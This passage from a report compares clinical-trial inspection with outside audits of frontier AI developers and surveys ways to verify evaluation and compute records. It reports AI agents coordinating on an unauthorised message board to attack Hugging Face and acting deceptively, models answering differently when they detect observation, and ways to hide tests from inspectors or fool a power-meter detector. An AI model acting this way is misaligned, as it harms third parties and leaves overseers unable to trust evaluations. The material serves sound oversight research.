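However, the company usually controls those records. The current good clinical practice guideline says a sponsor should not have exclusive control of the trial data, but the Illinois act has no such rule for AI. It requires the company to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the evaluation logs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed verifier would keep its own copy of each report and the supporting materials for at least five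 years. That would be useful if a company lost its copy, but it wouldn't show that the logs were true. Computing records might help show whether they were.

### Standards and permission

A common objection is that nobody has agreed on what a good audit is, or what a careful developer should do. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that NIST, the American standards institute, published in 2023. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but these hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

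The history of clinical trials suggests that inspection can start before there is an agreed standard. FDA staff were surveying the conduct of studies by 1972, six years before the agency published its laboratory rules and 24 years before the first international guideline on good clinical practice. Nobody needed a standard to see that Bio-Test had invented body weights, and auditors could likewise check without one whether an AI developer ran the test it described on the model it named. They do need an agreed standard to judge whether the test was good enough, and that will take longer.

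A harder problem is that in most places a developer doesn't need permission to release a model. The FDA's rejection of Panexcell's data and China's 2015 order both worked because drug companies need approval to sell their products. An American regulator that distrusted a developer's evaluation logs would have no approval to withhold. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would not solve this, because the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that the model was dangerous, and missing logs don't show that. The EU comes closer to the system for drugs, because the Commission can tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model even when there is no emergency, but the company doesn't need its approval to release the model.

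Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could make audits a condition of buying AI systems, especially for health and defence. The threat of losing sales would work best on companies that depend on government contracts.

### Secrets, money and speed

Companies resist giving access because they fear losing trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that even someone who can only query a model can sometimes extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation of it. The weights are the greatest worry, because a leak can't be undone and anyone who stole them could run the model, a risk with no equivalent in the inspection of patient charts.

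Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on the company's premises. The Illinois act follows this approach but seems to go too far, because it lets the company forbid auditors to take notes or to copy and remove materials. FDA inspectors may copy records, so they can later prove that a site changed them. An auditor who couldn't take notes would have to compare a later version of a log with their memory of the original. The FRONTIER Act is better for the largest developers, since it requires restrictions on verifiers to be narrow and requires verifiers to describe any material limits in their reports.

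Redaction is also disputed. Amodei said Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company which begins by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That is too strong, because some details of how to make a weapon should not be published. It would be fairer to redact the public version and give the regulator everything. Illinois doesn't guarantee that, but the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of whatever they redacted before publication.

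Payment is another weak point, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year. The firm that monitored the Ketek trial for the sponsor was in a similar position. Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result and any financial interest between the auditor and the company, but the company still chooses its auditor. The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps auditors honest, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But the fear of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving them.

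Under the EU regulation, the Commission appoints the experts and considers their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company they audit. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence, but it would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. That protection may be necessary to attract any verifiers at all, but it also gives them one less reason to be careful.

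Finally, auditors may fall behind the technology. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and such people are scarce. Models can also behave differently under examination. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported in August 2026 that models gave more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to AI company employees, though the effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. He said the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

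Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that sampling won't reveal new problems before they happen. The EU's rule on switching off logs hides evaluators from the company but not from the model, so it does little to help auditors see how the model behaves unobserved.

All of this is a stronger argument against relying on tests of the model than against inspecting the company's records. Testing methods can go out of date within months. But if a company ran a dangerous capability test 40 times and published only the three lowest scores, an inspector with the complete logs could discover this in the same way however capable the model was. Chiodo adds that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. FDA inspectors also begin with an interview,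 and at an AI developer, an engineer who remembers the other 37 runs could save inspectors weeks.

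## Outside examinations of AI developers so far

Almost every outsider who has examined a frontier developer's internal records did so with the developer's consent, usually on terms that gave the developer some control over the published report. Access to staff also depends on the developer. An engineer can tell an outsider about 37 unreported runs, for example, only if the company lets them talk.

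Most of the detailed examinations have involved METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, although the companies give it a lot of free computing credit. It is therefore more independent than the firm that Aventis paid to monitor the Ketek trial. But it needs the developers' permission to get access, and a company that disliked one review could decline the next.

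### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, with some passages redacted. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, received written answers to its questions and interviewed staff. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed another report, on Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing the unredacted version. An examiner with both versions can tell readers whether the missing passages matter. But METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

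In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) found in May that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. In a survey of 20 people, one answer is 5 per cent of the total. Trial inspectors look for the same kind of mistake, such as a clinic recording a missed visit as a visit without symptoms.

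METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR published its original review alongside a second one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers can see what the company originally got wrong.

Some reviews were much lighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

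A company's power to veto publication matters even for the reviews it doesn't veto. If a company invited ten reviews, vetoed the three harshest and left the other seven unchanged, each published review could include a true statement that the company had removed nothing from it, and readers would never learn about the other three.

### Two versions of the August report

METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research, and this time it could compare the public text with the private one. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures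 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not a false record, but it omitted a doubt that mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Only somebody with both versions could have noticed the difference, just as an inspector needs both the chart and the sponsor's listing to find a discrepancy.

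METR published the review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing doesn't show that the review caused the change.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The August review was part of a larger examination. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's work, compared with about one for an ordinary inspection of a trial site. METR held around 15 interviews and saw internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI, as well as benchmark scores for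 unreleased models. It took no payment. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but called this judgement very uncertain.

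Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

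Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A description of what made its research faster could help a competitor speed up too, which many people worried about AI would consider dangerous. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But the public evidence is compatible with almost no acceleration (1.1 times the old rate) and with nearly three times the old rate. Readers who accept "about twice" are mostly trusting METR, much as they would have to trust an inspector who announced a grade and withheld the findings.

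### Six days at OpenAI

METR also examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 28 July 2026 it said that to investigate such incidents thoroughly, outsiders would need, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The next day METR agreed to a much narrower investigation.

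Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment. They had agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI chose the period to examine, which ended on 13 July, so the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. According to METR (2026), OpenAI said it chose that end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. The transcripts the investigators read supported this. The causes of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope.

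The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had chosen the first batch of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they substantially revised the report as a result. Without the return visits, they would have written a less accurate report without knowing it.

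Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They explain that they had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They report that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

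Critics on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared, objected to calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and would decide whether to invite the same people again. Another reader pointed to the two return visits, which are some evidence of good faith. The critics also noticed that the investigators had relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and some copies of that model had taken part in the incident. One AI summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. GAO had a similar worry about FDA inspectors who use translators supplied by the factory. The investigators could hardly have avoided using AI, since the transcripts often ran to millions of words or word fragments each, but a model from another company would have been a better choice.

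Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood employee also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several weaknesses.

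### Evaluators who stay

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic has promised the evaluators access comparable to an employee's (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). They could follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions and talk directly to staff, so they might notice a problem that an inspector arriving two years later would have to reconstruct from files.

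Anthropic wrote in the announcement that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

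A letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for embedding evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

### Who approves the findings

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would expose trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

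Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's stated expectations of evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

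The terms improved. Under the older arrangement, Anthropic could veto a whole review. By November it could remove non-public facts, but METR could tell readers what kind of evidence was missing and how much it mattered, so readers would know if a developer had redacted heavily.

The improvement doesn't settle who should decide what counts as a trade secret. A company has a legitimate interest in hiding its training methods, but it may also want to hide embarrassing results, and the same paragraph can contain both. If the company decides alone, readers have to rely on the examiner to object to unjustified redactions. An independent referee who saw the unredacted report could rule on disputed passages.

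### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Examiners also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

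The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the stated problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher whose job includes talking to METR could still tell it something that company rules protect. An outsider would need to see the rules and the messages to judge between the accounts. The case shows that contact with an examiner can become part of a dispute over somebody's job, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI punished anyone for helping one. Other employees will probably be more careful about what they say.

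An AI company employee who talks to an invited evaluator is in a riskier position than a nurse who answers an FDA inspector's questions. The law requires the nurse's clinic to open its records, while the employee has only the company's permission and may not know exactly what it covers. Whistleblower laws mostly deal with reports to the authorities, so they may not protect an employee who talks to METR, a private body. Thakur avoided this risk at Ranbaxy by leaving the company and writing under a false name. Developers could reduce it by giving staff written permission to answer an examiner's questions and showing the examiner the text.

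### Scores that outsiders could not match

Outsiders have also found discrepancies without access to the company. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta announced that an experimental chat version had scored 1417, putting it in second place, on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. (A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes.) Users soon noticed that the version on the website wrote longer and chattier answers than the one they had downloaded.

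Meta had mentioned in the small print of its announcement that it had optimised the tested version for conversation. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta said it experimented with many custom versions. It denied a separate rumour that it had trained the model on test questions, and blamed early technical problems for the uneven quality that users reported.

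*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) later reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of ten points, the highest score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high on average. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had just left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had not led the Llama 4 team, but his was an insider's account, and it came nine months after the scores were published.

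Former employees accused Ranbaxy of a similar substitution, testing the brand-name drug in place of its own copy. The main difference is that Meta disclosed the change, though not prominently. Meta's users could also check more easily than an FDA inspector could, because they could download the released model and try it. If Meta had kept the model on its own servers, users would have found it harder to establish that the company had tested a different version.

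A second case shows how an honest company can produce a similar gap. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it scored about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of the problems. OpenAI's original chart had included a lower score close to Epoch's. Outsiders had no record of the version and settings behind each score, so they could only guess how much each explanation contributed.

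### Compared with a trial inspection

| Case | Who started it | Scope | Raw records | Control over publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA trial inspection | The FDA | The FDA decides | Inspectors read and copy them | The FDA | Rejecting data, disqualification, referral for prosecution |
| METR's May 2026 review | Agreed with Anthropic | One section of a report | Some non-public material | METR published both versions | None |
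| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Agreed with Anthropic | One section of a report | Internal report only | Anthropic could veto | None |
| METR's November 2026 assessment, with the August review | Agreed with Anthropic | Speed of AI research | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose this | None |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI asked for it | Seven questions, dates set by OpenAI | Transcripts that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI could redact | None |
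| Accenture at Anthropic | Agreed with Anthropic | Models, safeguards and company conduct | Access like an employee's | No standard yet | None announced |
| Llama 4 on LMArena | Users | One leaderboard score | None, but anyone could run the released model | Nobody | A lower ranking |

Invited examiners can see a great deal. METR saw more at Anthropic than most inspectors see at a sponsor, and spent far longer there. But a developer with something to hide can decline, postpone or narrow the examination without legal penalty, whereas a trial site that refuses an inspector can have its data rejected and its doctor barred from running trials. The developers that have opened their records may therefore be more careful than those that haven't, so good results from them are weak evidence about the others.

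Trial inspectors also have more definite claims to check. A drug application lists each patient's readings, and an inspector can look up any of them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. METR's most concrete findings at Anthropic support this argument, because they concerned specific figures the company had given, a survey total and a factor of two.

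The FDA also blacks out names and trade secrets in the inspection documents it releases, but its own reviewers see everything before they decide on the drug. At Anthropic, METR saw the evidence but had no power to act on it, while Congress, which does have power, got the redacted version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would give the full report to people who could act on it, and Anthropic's competitors would not see it if the committee kept it confidential.

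## Evaluation records and compute logs as evidence

Epoch AI would not have had to guess about OpenAI's o3 score if it had seen the version and settings behind it. Evaluation software can record these details automatically. For example, *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing language models, saves a log file for every test run. The log format is public, so it is a good guide to what an inspector could ask any developer to produce.

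### What an evaluation log contains

The table compares the records of a clinical trial with the log of a hypothetical test, in which a developer checks whether its model can break into 500 computers and find the secret file on each. The log fields come from *inspect_ai.log*, the UK AI Security Institute's reference manual for the log format.

| Evaluation log | Clinical trial |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | Drug and batch number |
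| Version of the test and of its code | Version of the protocol |
| Model settings, with limits on tokens, messages and time | Dose and schedule |
| Tools and the simulated computer | Equipment at the site |
| Identity number of each task | List of enrolled patients |
| Prompts and the whole conversation | Patient's chart |
| Model's final output | Reading on the cuff |
| Scorer (the program or model that marks the output) and its score | Rater and rating |
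| Errors, retries and cancelled tasks | Missed visits and excluded patients |
| Start and end times, tokens used | Visit dates and tablet count |
| Earlier values of edited scores | Audit trail |

A low score makes a model look safe, so an inspector should look first for anything that held the score down. One possible cause is the limit on tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. A model that has to stop after 20,000 tokens may fail a task it would have finished with 200,000. This is like testing a drug for side effects at a tenth of the normal dose. Missing tasks are easier to spot because the log records both the planned number and the number completed. If the developer planned 500 and completed 430, the inspector can ask what happened to the other 70.

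The model's name is the least reliable field because it is only text and can be wrong, as the drug label was in the govorestat trial. The recorded code version can also be wrong, but the log includes a flag that shows when someone had changed the code without saving a new version.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, a guide to keeping these records, explains that when somebody retries a failed test, the software writes a new file and keeps the old one, so an inspector can see both. If somebody corrects a score with the software's own editing function, the log keeps the old value and can record the editor's name and reason. By default, the log includes the conversations, but the software saves the raw data exchanged with the model only for the first few calls and for calls that fail. An inspector who wanted the equivalent of a laboratory instrument's own file would need the developer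 to have turned on full logging beforehand.

The edit history also depends on the editor's honesty. Editors type in their own names, and anyone who can save to the folder could open a log as text, replace a score and leave the history blank.

### A chain of three entries

A hash function can expose that kind of change. It turns any file into a short code, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. A developer can chain its logs by calculating each log's hash from the log and the previous log's hash.

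Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. Each new code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the number of tasks the model solved, and dividing by 97. For the first entry, the previous code is set to zero.

| Entry | Tasks solved | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 7 × 0 + 212 = 212 | 18 |
| 2 | 305 | 7 × 18 + 305 = 431 | 43 |
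| 3 | 198 | 7 × 43 + 198 = 499 | 14 |

Suppose the developer later wants to hide the second run, in which the model did worryingly well. If it deletes that entry, the last code becomes 33 instead of 14. If it changes 305 to 205, the last code becomes 90. An inspector who wrote down the 14 at the time will notice either change. (A forger could beat the toy version by changing 305 to 208, which leaves the same remainder. With a good real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.)

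The hash chain is useless unless somebody outside the company holds a recent hash, because the developer could otherwise alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The developer could send the latest hash to a regulator every evening, which would cost almost nothing and reveal no trade secrets. The hash would serve part of the purpose of the certified copies that hospitals are supposed to keep under the European guideline, but it could only show that data is missing, not replace it as a hospital's copy can.

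A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the developer made it, and a run that nobody entered leaves no gap.

### Running the test again

Unlike a patient's visit, an AI test can happen again, provided the developer has kept what the model needs to repeat its work.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists what a checker has to know: the model's design and weights, the precision of its arithmetic, the sampling settings and the random seed. A model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The noise comes from a generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed.

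Even then, two runs can differ without fraud, because computers round their sums and the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each sum rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Processors change the order depending on how many requests they are handling at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the random noise turned off, gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

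When the researchers fixed the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix also made the model slower. In another test, a set of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another program for running models. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs that matched exactly on two machines with the same type of processor, but tiny differences between processor types. A developer could therefore make its safety tests repeatable if it accepted slower runs and recorded which processors it used. It would have to decide this before the test, since an inspector can't make the test repeatable afterwards.

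For tests without such preparation, Karvonen and colleagues offer a statistical check that feeds a recorded answer back into a trusted copy of the model, with the original seed, and compares each token with the one the copy would have chosen. Over 98 per cent of tokens match if the provider was honest. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly separate honest answers from those of a less precise version of the model that stored its numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. The check takes little compute, because models process existing text several times faster than they generate it. It did worse when honest providers' machines varied. For one model, it could not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness setting.

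The inspector needn't repeat every task. If the developer had falsified the answers to 25 of the 500 tasks, a random sample of 50 would include at least one false answer about 93 per cent of the time. Unlike a false chart, a false answer could normally be detected just by repeating the task and finding a mismatch.

A match proves that the model could have given the recorded answer, but not that the developer ran the test only once. A developer could run the whole test 40 times with different seeds and publish the lowest score, and every token of that run would still match. For a model that solves 30 per cent of the tasks on average, that score could be about four percentage points too low. The inspector should also run the test with a few seeds that the developer did not choose.

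Inspectors can't rerun an evaluation if the developer has deleted the model, or if even its own researchers can't use it, as OpenAI said of the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Tests of agents also depend on the tools and simulated computers the agents used. The evaluation software Inspect can export a run's configuration so that somebody can repeat it, but a task that used a live website may run differently each time.

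### Counting processor hours

Public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and re-running the published tests won't show it either. But running a withheld test still uses processors, and the compute log may include a record of that use.

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports one run of a test with 500 tasks, ten attempts at each and 200,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of one billion tokens. If a processor handles 500 tokens a second, the run takes two million seconds, or about 556 processor-hours. The compute log shows 2,800 processor-hours under the test's name, enough for about five runs, so the developer has to explain about four runs it didn't report.

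The discrepancy may have a good explanation, such as crashed jobs, a second model that scored the answers, or processors that sat idle while booked. The biggest uncertainty is the speed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports 202 tokens a second for a small model on one graphics processor. At that speed, the reported run would take 1,375 hours, and the compute log would cover only about two runs. At 100 tokens a second, one run would take 2,778 hours and there would be no discrepancy. The inspector should therefore time a few tasks on the developer's own equipment instead of accepting the developer's figure for speed.

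The same calculation can expose invented results. If the compute log shows 60 hours for a test that needs 556, the developer probably ran a much smaller test than it described. It could hide this by running something else for 500 hours under the test's name, but it would then use as much compute as the full test.

Comparing evaluation records with compute logs, like counting tablets at a clinic, is most convincing when different parties keep the two records. If a developer rents its processors, inspectors can check its evaluation records against bills from the cloud company, which has no obvious reason to help hide a test. But a developer that owns its data centres keeps both records, and one administrator might be able to alter them together.

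### Tests inside sealed hardware

Another way to limit tampering is to run the test where the developer can't interfere. Some processors can set aside an encrypted area, called a trusted execution environment, that is designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the developer submits its encrypted model and the auditor submits the encrypted questions and scoring program, and neither sees the other's material. The protected area runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the questions and the program. The statement goes into a public log.

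A user can later get signed confirmation that an answer came from the model that was tested. Such confirmation would have shown which version of Llama 4 Maverick had earned its place on LMArena.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on an eight-billion-parameter model compressed to fit. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on the graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. At those rates the billion-token test would cost $58,000 instead of $1,200 and take one machine 17 years. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors, and the protection itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with the same protection could cut the overhead to as little as five times.

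Compression also changed the model being tested. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version. In a dangerous capability test, a drop like that would make the model look safer than the one customers use.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found weaknesses in such protected areas before. The design doesn't cover attacks that cut off the machine's connection, so a developer running the machine might be able to keep a bad result out of the public log.

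### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers behind it, and it needs no trusted hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such a proof for language models. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them, so it could not later swap in a different model. It then proves that those weights produce a claimed figure on an agreed set of test texts.

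These proofs are far too slow for frontier models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take 61 days, and the billion-token test would take about 84,000 years without splitting up the work. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the method as still prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines gaps between the assumptions behind such certificates and how they work in practice. For now, an inspector would learn more from re-running 50 tasks than from these proofs.

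### Checking how much computing went into training

Inspectors may also need to know how much compute a developer used to train a model. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, applies only above 10^26 operations, so a developer could avoid it by underreporting its compute.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check developers' records of their training runs, partly modelled on nuclear inspections. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that repeating the training in a transcript would produce each snapshot. If one chip in 100 had worked on a secret run, and each of those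 chips had saved a snapshot of it, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of those chips about 95 per cent of the time.

Governments would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. The scheme also misses small training runs, including those that modify an existing model, and these can be enough to make the model dangerous.

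Later work puts the measuring equipment outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and time-stamping all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If an inspector later asked, the developer would have to show that its declared jobs accounted for the traffic. The scheme doesn't cover data centres that the inspector doesn't know about.

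For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI processor and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A detector that had learned only from readings of permitted work (answering prompts and idling) was set to raise an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the answers, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 processors would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour, but a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain.

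The operator could also make the detector miss hidden training by adding training to the recordings that set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely, and the inspector had no sign that anything was wrong.

A meter like this would be little help in finding undisclosed safety tests. The four unexplained runs in the example consist of answering prompts, just like the work the detector learned to ignore. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) adds that a power meter can't confirm by itself that the declared work ran, which requires methods such as re-running the work or a cryptographic proof.

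### Tests that leave no trace

A developer that wanted to hide the four extra runs could have used machines the inspector did not know about, or run them in the same data centre and labelled them "debugging". The inspector can reasonably guard against false labels by searching the stored prompts of every job for the wording of the 500 tasks. This works only if the developer kept the prompts and did not reword the tasks.

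Small tests are much harder to find. A written exam of 500 questions about growing a dangerous virus, with 2,000 tokens per answer, comes to one million tokens. One processor could finish it in 33 minutes at the speed in the example. A cluster of 10,000 processors has 240,000 processor-hours a day, so nobody would notice that half hour in the totals. The inspector would need the individual job records or an employee who remembered the exam.

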